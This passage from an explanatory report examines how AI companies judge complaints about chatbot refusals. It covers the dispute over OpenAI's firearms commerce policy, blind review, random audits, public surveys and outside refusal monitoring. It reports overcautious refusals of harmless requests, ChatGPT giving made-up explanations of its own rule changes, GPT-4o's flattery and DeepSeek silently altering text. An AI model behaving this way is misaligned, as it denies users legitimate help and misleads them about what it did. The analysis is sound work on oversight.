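Campaigns of this kind can supply information missing from user feedback, because an attacker who gets the school maps he asked for has no reason to complain. When a group poses as an attacker and publishes the responses, the company can check them. But campaigners choose tests that make their point, so their figures don't measure how often ordinary users get dangerous answers.

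### A policy update one day after a campaign report

Gun-rights campaigners complain as well. In February 2026 the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, published *AI Bias on Guns, Crime*, which accuses chatbots of a liberal bias but is more about their opinions than their refusals. In October, Lee Williams, a journalist writing for a gun-rights group's reporting project, made a more specific complaint. He claimed that ChatGPT had adopted anti-gun rules the day after a gun-control group asked for them.

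Everytown for Gun Safety published recommendations for AI companies on 28 September 2026, and OpenAI updated its commerce policies the next day. Williams linked this to the experience of Gennifer Hesseling, who runs a gun shop with her husband in Lima, Ohio. She said ChatGPT had written advertisements for the shop for more than a year. In October it refused to help promote gold-plated pistols.

The documents don't support the claim that Everytown caused the policy change. OpenAI's *Commerce policies* (2026) bars firearms, ammunition and firearm accessories from product listings in ChatGPT's shopping features. A copy of the version OpenAI published on 14 April, more than five months before Everytown's report, contains an identical line. The September version added bans on other items, including dietary supplements, recalled products and smoking accessories, but left the firearms rule unchanged.

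In addition, the policy governs which products merchants can list in ChatGPT's shopping features, whereas Hesseling wanted help writing advertisements to post elsewhere. OpenAI's general usage policies, in force since October 2025, prohibit using its services for weapons procurement, a ban that may or may not cover a licensed dealer's advertising.

Even if OpenAI had changed the firearms rule on 29 September, the date alone would prove little. Suppose that OpenAI changes a rule related to weapons or violence ten times a year, and that campaigners, lawmakers or journalists publish ten reports a year on the subject, all on random days. Each change then has about a 5.5% chance of falling on the day of a report or the day after. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is

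1 − (1 − 20/365)^10 ≈ 0.43

Even without any influence, a coincidence like this would happen in more than four years out of ten. These numbers are invented, but the chance grows with the number of reports and rule changes, and 2026 had many of both. A new policy that covers dozens of product types also probably takes more than a day to write.

Better evidence of influence would be a company statement, internal messages, or a new rule that matches a campaigner's unusual wording. The change to Fable 5's hidden safeguard is a stronger case than this one because Anthropic's spokesperson admitted the mistake and the company responded directly to the criticism in its announcement.

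ChatGPT's own account is not good evidence either way. Hesseling repeatedly asked the chatbot why it had changed and got several answers, including that its earlier help had broken its current limits and that it had no verified date for any change. When the gun-rights project asked ChatGPT about its rules, it first claimed that it couldn't help promote legal gun sales, then said it had put this too broadly. A chatbot can look up published policies, but it has no reliable information about when OpenAI retrained it or adjusted a filter, and it can produce a plausible explanation anyway.

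Other users may not have met the same refusals. Townhall's *Can AI Developers Be Trusted on 2A Rights?* (2026) repeated Williams's claim, but reported that ChatGPT had readily recommended a silencer for its columnist's rifle and answered questions about transferring guns within a family. Helping someone choose a silencer to buy seems at least as close to weapons procurement as writing an advertisement. ChatGPT may have applied its rules inconsistently, as Claude did with the story about aliens, or OpenAI may have changed a model or filter that affected only some requests.

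Hesseling had a fair complaint whichever explanation is right. If the rules allow a licensed dealer to get help with advertising, the refusal was a mistake. If they don't, ChatGPT had been breaking them for a year, and a paying customer had built part of her business on help she was never supposed to get. OpenAI could find out which is true by checking the rules, model and filters that applied to her old and new conversations.

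## Checks on feedback before it changes refusal rules

OpenAI could settle Gennifer Hesseling's complaint by comparing her request with its rules, without counting how many other gun dealers have complained. A company can review any complaint this way and can also measure its errors with methods that don't depend on who complains. Some companies already use such checks but have published little evidence of how well the checks work for refusals.

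### Judging the request without the rating

When a user complains about a refusal, the company can give a reviewer the written policy and the conversation up to and including the refused request, then ask whether the policy allows the request. The reviewer doesn't see the user's rating or comment. Ideally they don't see the refusal either, because it could influence their judgement. If the company mixes in requests that nobody complained about, reviewers can't assume that every case led to a complaint.

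Reviewing complaints corrects for people's dislike of refusals. In the worked example, accurate reviewers would pick out the 60 mistaken refusals among the 420 complaints and reject the other 360. If a group then filed 1,000 reports against refusals to help people get into someone else's email, reviewers would reject those too, so the campaign would waste their time but not change the rules.

A count of complaints leaves out the details that determine whether each one is fair. For example, a post on OpenAI's community forum titled "The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No." cited Altman's October 2025 promise of erotica for adults. A reviewer would reject the complaint if the refused request was for erotica, which the rules still prohibited, but uphold it if the request was for art that the rules allowed.

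Reviewers make mistakes, and some rules are so vague that two careful readers will disagree. A company can give the same requests to two reviewers, but the share of cases on which they agree can be misleading. If each of them labels a random 10% of refusals as mistaken, they will still agree on 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). *Cohen's kappa*, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

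κ = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

Two such reviewers would agree on 82% of cases by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, their kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. With agreement this low, the company should clarify the rule before it adjusts a filter.

OpenAI has partly automated this kind of judgement. In *Collective alignment* (2025), it asked members of the public to rank possible chatbot responses and had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. OpenAI warns that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec, and that a different model might interpret it differently. Peng and colleagues also used a model as the judge in refusal validation, their step for correcting unjustified complaints,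 but without any company's policy.

Blind review of complaints is sensible, but little direct evidence supports it. Even perfect reviewers would miss the 940 people in the worked example who were mistakenly refused and didn't report it.

### Checking a random sample

To find those silent cases, a company can draw refusals at random and have reviewers judge them in the same way. Suppose reviewers read 400 of the 10,000 refusals in the worked example and judge 40 of them mistaken. The estimated rate is 10%, and its standard error is

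√(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) = 0.015

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side, from 7.1% to 12.9%, so the week probably had between 710 and 1,290 mistaken refusals. That number could not be estimated from the 60 complaints. Precision depends almost entirely on sample size, so 400 cases would give nearly the same precision for a chatbot that refused 10 million requests. Halving the width of the interval would take 1,600 cases.

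Reviewers' errors can distort the estimate. If they misjudge 5% of cases of each kind, they will label 38 of the 40 mistaken refusals correctly and wrongly add 18 of the 360 justified ones, which makes 56, or 14%. If more senior reviewers recheck some of the cases, the company can estimate these error rates and correct the result:

true rate = (observed rate − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

Here *a* is the share of justified refusals that reviewers call mistaken, and *b* is the share of mistaken refusals that they call justified. In the example, (0.14 − 0.05) / 0.90 gives 10% again.

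Harmful compliance is harder to measure because it is much rarer among answers than mistakes are among refusals. Suppose the chatbot gave a million answers that week, and 1,000 of them went to requests it should have refused. A random sample of 400 answers would have a 67% chance of containing none of those 1,000. Finding none would show only that the rate was probably below 0.75%, or 7,500 bad answers in a million.

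A company can do better by sampling more heavily from answers that are likely to be bad. Suppose a classifier marks 20,000 of the answers as sensitive, and these include 800 of the 1,000 bad ones. Reviewers who read 400 of the marked answers would find about 16 bad ones, and could estimate that the marked answers include roughly 420 to 1,180 in total. The other 200 bad answers are spread among the 980,000 unmarked ones, where even a large sample might miss them.

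Before changing a filter, the company can run the new version on recorded requests without sending anyone the answers, then have reviewers judge a sample of the requests the new version would allow. The table compares two invented filters for the worked example, using the same complaint rates as before (6% for mistaken refusals and 4% for justified ones).

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests it would answer | 2,000 | 500 |
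| Mistaken refusals corrected | 300 | 400 |
| New harmful compliance | 1,700 | 100 |
| Fall in complaints | 86 | 28 |

Filter A removes three times as many complaints, but filter B is better on both kinds of error, so a company that looked only at complaints would choose the wrong filter.

OpenAI has shown that this kind of sampling is practical by measuring GPT-5's sycophancy on a random sample of responses to real users. For refusals, its published results on GPT-5.3 Instant covered only one of the two errors, responses that broke the rules. An audit also requires somebody to read private conversations. If the company samples only users who consent, some self-selection returns, because people who ask about illnesses or crimes may be less likely to agree.

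Audits also leave the selective labels problem unsolved, because reviewers still can't see what people would have done with the answers.

### Asking the public

A company can also consult people chosen to resemble the public, who are not reacting to a refusal of their own requests. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), in 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into technology, asked about 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. They sought a sample that roughly matched US adults in age, gender, income and geography. Participants voted on proposed rules or added their own on Polis, an online platform for group deliberation.

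Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) reports that the results became 75 principles, which Anthropic compared with its 58 existing ones. Researchers then trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), the research paper on the experiment, found that the public's model showed less social bias and performed as well on language and mathematics tests. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the subject positively where one might have expected a refusal. In 2024, Anthropic adopted one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, for its Claude 3 models.

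OpenAI's 2025 survey was wider but less representative. It recruited about 1,000 people who could read English and lived in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each participant saw 5 to 20 requests on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the choice. Participants agreed with the model that applied the Model Spec about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness. Disagreement was concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, subjects where chatbots often refuse.

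Public opinion persuaded OpenAI to clarify a rule but not to drop the ones it considered protective. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that ChatGPT may write political content for a broad audience. Participants also wanted political content tailored to individuals, but OpenAI declined to allow it because of the risk of mass targeting. They supported erotica for consenting adults too, but OpenAI postponed that decision to do more research, two months before Altman's promise.

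A survey can also support refusing. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published the criteria that participants in the OpenAI survey wrote and rated for each request. One request came from an imaginary manager who thought women were too emotional for leadership and wanted to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants wanted the chatbot to warn him about the legal penalties and challenge the stereotype. On average, they rated helping him negatively, even if the advice stayed within the law. A real manager with that request would probably have given a response that warned and challenged him a thumbs-down.

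The researchers then tested whether scores based on these criteria predicted the preferences of 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before. When two responses had different scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the combined ranking of all participants on about 75% of pairs. The survey therefore predicted the group's preferences fairly well but individual preferences only weakly, so no single default would please everyone.

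Surveys have other weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges that its participants judged each response in isolation, so they considered erotica, for example, without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance. It also never asked them whether its final proposals matched what they meant. A researcher who read their explanations noticed that they wanted the chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the company's automated method for turning rankings into rules missed.

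The choice of participants matters as much as the number. Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings of chatbot responses from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and found that men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. A sample with too many men might therefore favour looser rules. Even a representative sample gives little weight to the people with the most at stake. If one user in 200 is vulnerable, as in the earlier example, a sample of 1,000 will include only about five vulnerable users.

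Companies also differ in how much they claim for such exercises. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) says that external feedback shaped the update and that pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some of the changes, but it acknowledges that these studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

### Limiting accounts and spotting campaigns

Limiting how many reports count from each account reduces the influence of persistent or dishonest users. In the earlier example, 200 accounts filed five reports each, and honest complaints about mistaken refusals fell to 4% of the total. If the company counts only one report per account on each subject, the campaign supplies 200 reports and the honest share rises to 60 out of 620, or about 10%. If the company could also tell that ten people owned all 200 accounts, the campaign would supply ten reports and the honest share would return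 to 14%. Detecting shared ownership might require proof of identity, which many honest users would not want to provide.

A gentler approach is to let each additional report count for less. Hitzig and colleagues did something similar, for a different reason, in one of their scoring methods. The weight of a criterion grew with the fourth root of the number of people who had rated it, so a criterion rated by 16 people counted twice as much as one with the same average rating from a single person. Under that rule, 200 reports would count about 3.8 times as much as one. The drawback is that reports from 200 real patients with the same grievance would be discounted just as heavily.

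Screening for coordination means checking for groups of new accounts, similar wording or bursts of reports. The simulated attacks on Chatbot Arena showed that careful attackers can avoid detection by mixing in normal votes. Screening can also flag honest users. When Fable 5's filters blocked ordinary biology questions, many scientists complained within days of each other, which could have looked like a campaign in the records. A company that suspects coordination can still review a few of the refused requests, since the complaints may be correct even if they are coordinated.

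Limiting accounts also does not stop people from gaining by lying about what they want. Preventing that would require a strategyproof rule, which has the drawbacks described earlier.

Article 23 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires online platforms, such as social networks, to suspend for a reasonable period their handling of notices and complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. The platform must warn the person first and assess each case individually, considering the number of unfounded complaints, their share of all the person's complaints, the seriousness of the misuse and, where possible, the person's intent.

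The share of a user's complaints that are baseless matters because heavy users of a complaints system are often its most useful ones. Someone who files 100 complaints, five of them baseless, has sent as many baseless complaints as someone who files five, all baseless, but 95% of the first person's complaints are valid.

The article applies to services that publish users' content, so it probably doesn't cover ratings of private chatbot conversations. Its approach could still work for appeals, where a user claims that a refusal was wrong, because a reviewer can find that claim unfounded. It doesn't suit thumbs ratings, because an honest thumbs-down on a justified refusal is not an unfounded claim.

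### Different access for different people

Sometimes a user's complaint about a refusal is fair, but lifting the restriction for everyone would be dangerous. Anthropic handles such cases among security professionals by checking those who apply for an exemption and leaving the default unchanged. Suppose a filter blocks 10,000 requests about exploiting software flaws, 6,000 from defenders and 4,000 from criminals. Removing the filter would let all of them through. If the company instead exempts applicants who account for half of the defenders' requests and 1% of the criminals', it answers 3,000 legitimate requests and 40 criminal ones.

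The other 3,000 legitimate requests remain blocked. They may come from students, hobbyists and people at small firms who have no paperwork to prove their purpose, or from people who would rather not identify themselves. Verified access also lowers the share of blocked requests that are legitimate from 60% to 43% (3,000 out of 6,960), so a company that gave the remaining complaints the same weight as before would be too ready to loosen the filter.

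Personal settings need no proof of identity and suit matters of taste, such as swearing or blunt feedback on a short story. Kirk and colleagues suggest three layers of control, in which laws set limits that nobody can change, the company adds its own restrictions, and users choose what they like within both. A company could treat feedback the same way, letting a user's thumbs-down adjust that user's own settings but requiring stronger evidence before it affects the company's restrictions.

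Settings keep one person's preferences from affecting other users, but they don't protect the person who chose them. Kirk and colleagues list dependence on the chatbot and reinforcement of the user's biases among the risks of personalisation. In the therapy experiment by Williams and colleagues, the gambler wanted encouragement and would have chosen the version that gave it. Settings also don't help when a request threatens someone else, since the woman whose email is at risk has no say in her former husband's preferences.

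### Monitoring refusals from outside

A company can examine its own refusals more closely than anyone else, but outsiders can test what its chatbot refuses without its permission. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built AI Watchman, a system that regularly asks models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics. Because the researchers choose the requests and reuse them, the results don't depend on who complains or on changes in what users ask.

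In the summer of 2025, researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat encyclopedia pages. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%, which supports OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refused less. DeepSeek's model refused about 2.5% of pages overall, but about 31% of those on subjects that are politically sensitive in China. The company's rules may require these refusals, since Chinese law restricts what chatbots may say, even though refusing to repeat an encyclopedia article looks like an obvious mistake.

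The system also detected changes that OpenAI had not announced. In late August, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not increase. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from 0% to 20% because it began refusing two pages it had previously repeated.

Models can respond differently to the same prompt, so two pages are weak evidence. Dai and colleagues therefore ran some of the prompts 100 more times each on GPT-4.1, which had also begun refusing more pages about abortion. It refused the "History of abortion" page every time and never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. It refused the page on anti-abortion movements 75 times, although that page had never been refused in the regular checks. The researchers concluded that refusals on the subject had probably increased.

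The 75% figure shows why single checks are unreliable. If a model always refuses a page with a probability of 75%, two checks of that page will give different results with a probability of

2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375

More than a third of the time, the system would show a change when nothing had changed. Repeating every request would solve this, but Dai and colleagues estimate that it could raise the cost a hundredfold. Without repetition, they estimate that a year of weekly checks costs $11,180 to $14,300 in fees to the model companies.

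Outside monitoring can show that behaviour changed but rarely why. Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion medication in the same week as the abortion refusals. The researchers mention the bill as a possible influence but stress that they can't establish that it was one. The timing is no better evidence here than it is for the claim that Everytown changed OpenAI's firearms policy.

AI Watchman covers only part of refusal policy. Wikipedia pages are mostly harmless, so it can detect excessive refusals but not harmful compliance. Few people ask a chatbot to repeat a long article, and about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals gave length as a reason. The reported rates also exclude responses that omit or change content without saying so. For example, DeepSeek replaced a text about Taiwan with one calling the island an "inalienable part of China". If companies replace open refusals with partial answers,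 monitors that look for refusal phrases will record an improvement even if users get no more of what they asked for.

### When the complaint is about the rule

These checks could give companies a respectable way to ignore users' complaints. A company writes the policy, hires the reviewers and decides which complaints count as coordinated, so it can describe the complaints it rejects as biased or unfounded. It has a commercial reason to do so when fixing the problem would be expensive.

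The risk is greatest when the rule itself is wrong. Fable 5's hidden safeguard worked as Anthropic intended, so a reviewer who checked the developers' complaints against the policy would have rejected them, although the company later conceded the point. The complaints about GPT-4o's flattery would have passed the same check because the Model Spec already prohibited flattery. A company could also dismiss expert testers' concerns, like those raised before that GPT-4o launch, as easily as it dismisses users' complaints.

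A company therefore needs to handle complaints about its rules separately from complaints about how the chatbot applied them. A reviewer who finds that the chatbot correctly refused a historian's question under OpenAI's October 2026 restrictions can still record that the refusal blocked legitimate work. If many such notes accumulate, the company has a reason to reconsider the rule, and it can survey the public. However, a survey doesn't remove the conflict of interest. In 2025 OpenAI chose the questions for its survey, interpreted the answers and decided which proposals to adopt, and it lists the legitimacy of this process among its concerns.

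The Digital Services Act offers a partial answer because it limits platforms' control over complaints. Platforms must give reasons for their decisions, and people who disagree can take the dispute to a certified outside body. Platforms must also have qualified staff supervise complaint decisions rather than leave them entirely to software. No comparable rules appear to cover ordinary chatbot refusals, but a company could adopt these safeguards voluntarily.

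The company could let an independent organisation recheck a random sample of the complaints it rejected. If the organisation read 100 of them and found no errors, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of all the rejections were wrong. That would be good evidence that reviewers were applying the rules honestly, though it wouldn't show whether the rules were too strict. Account limits and screening for coordination need outside checks most, because they can remove complaints before anyone has read them.
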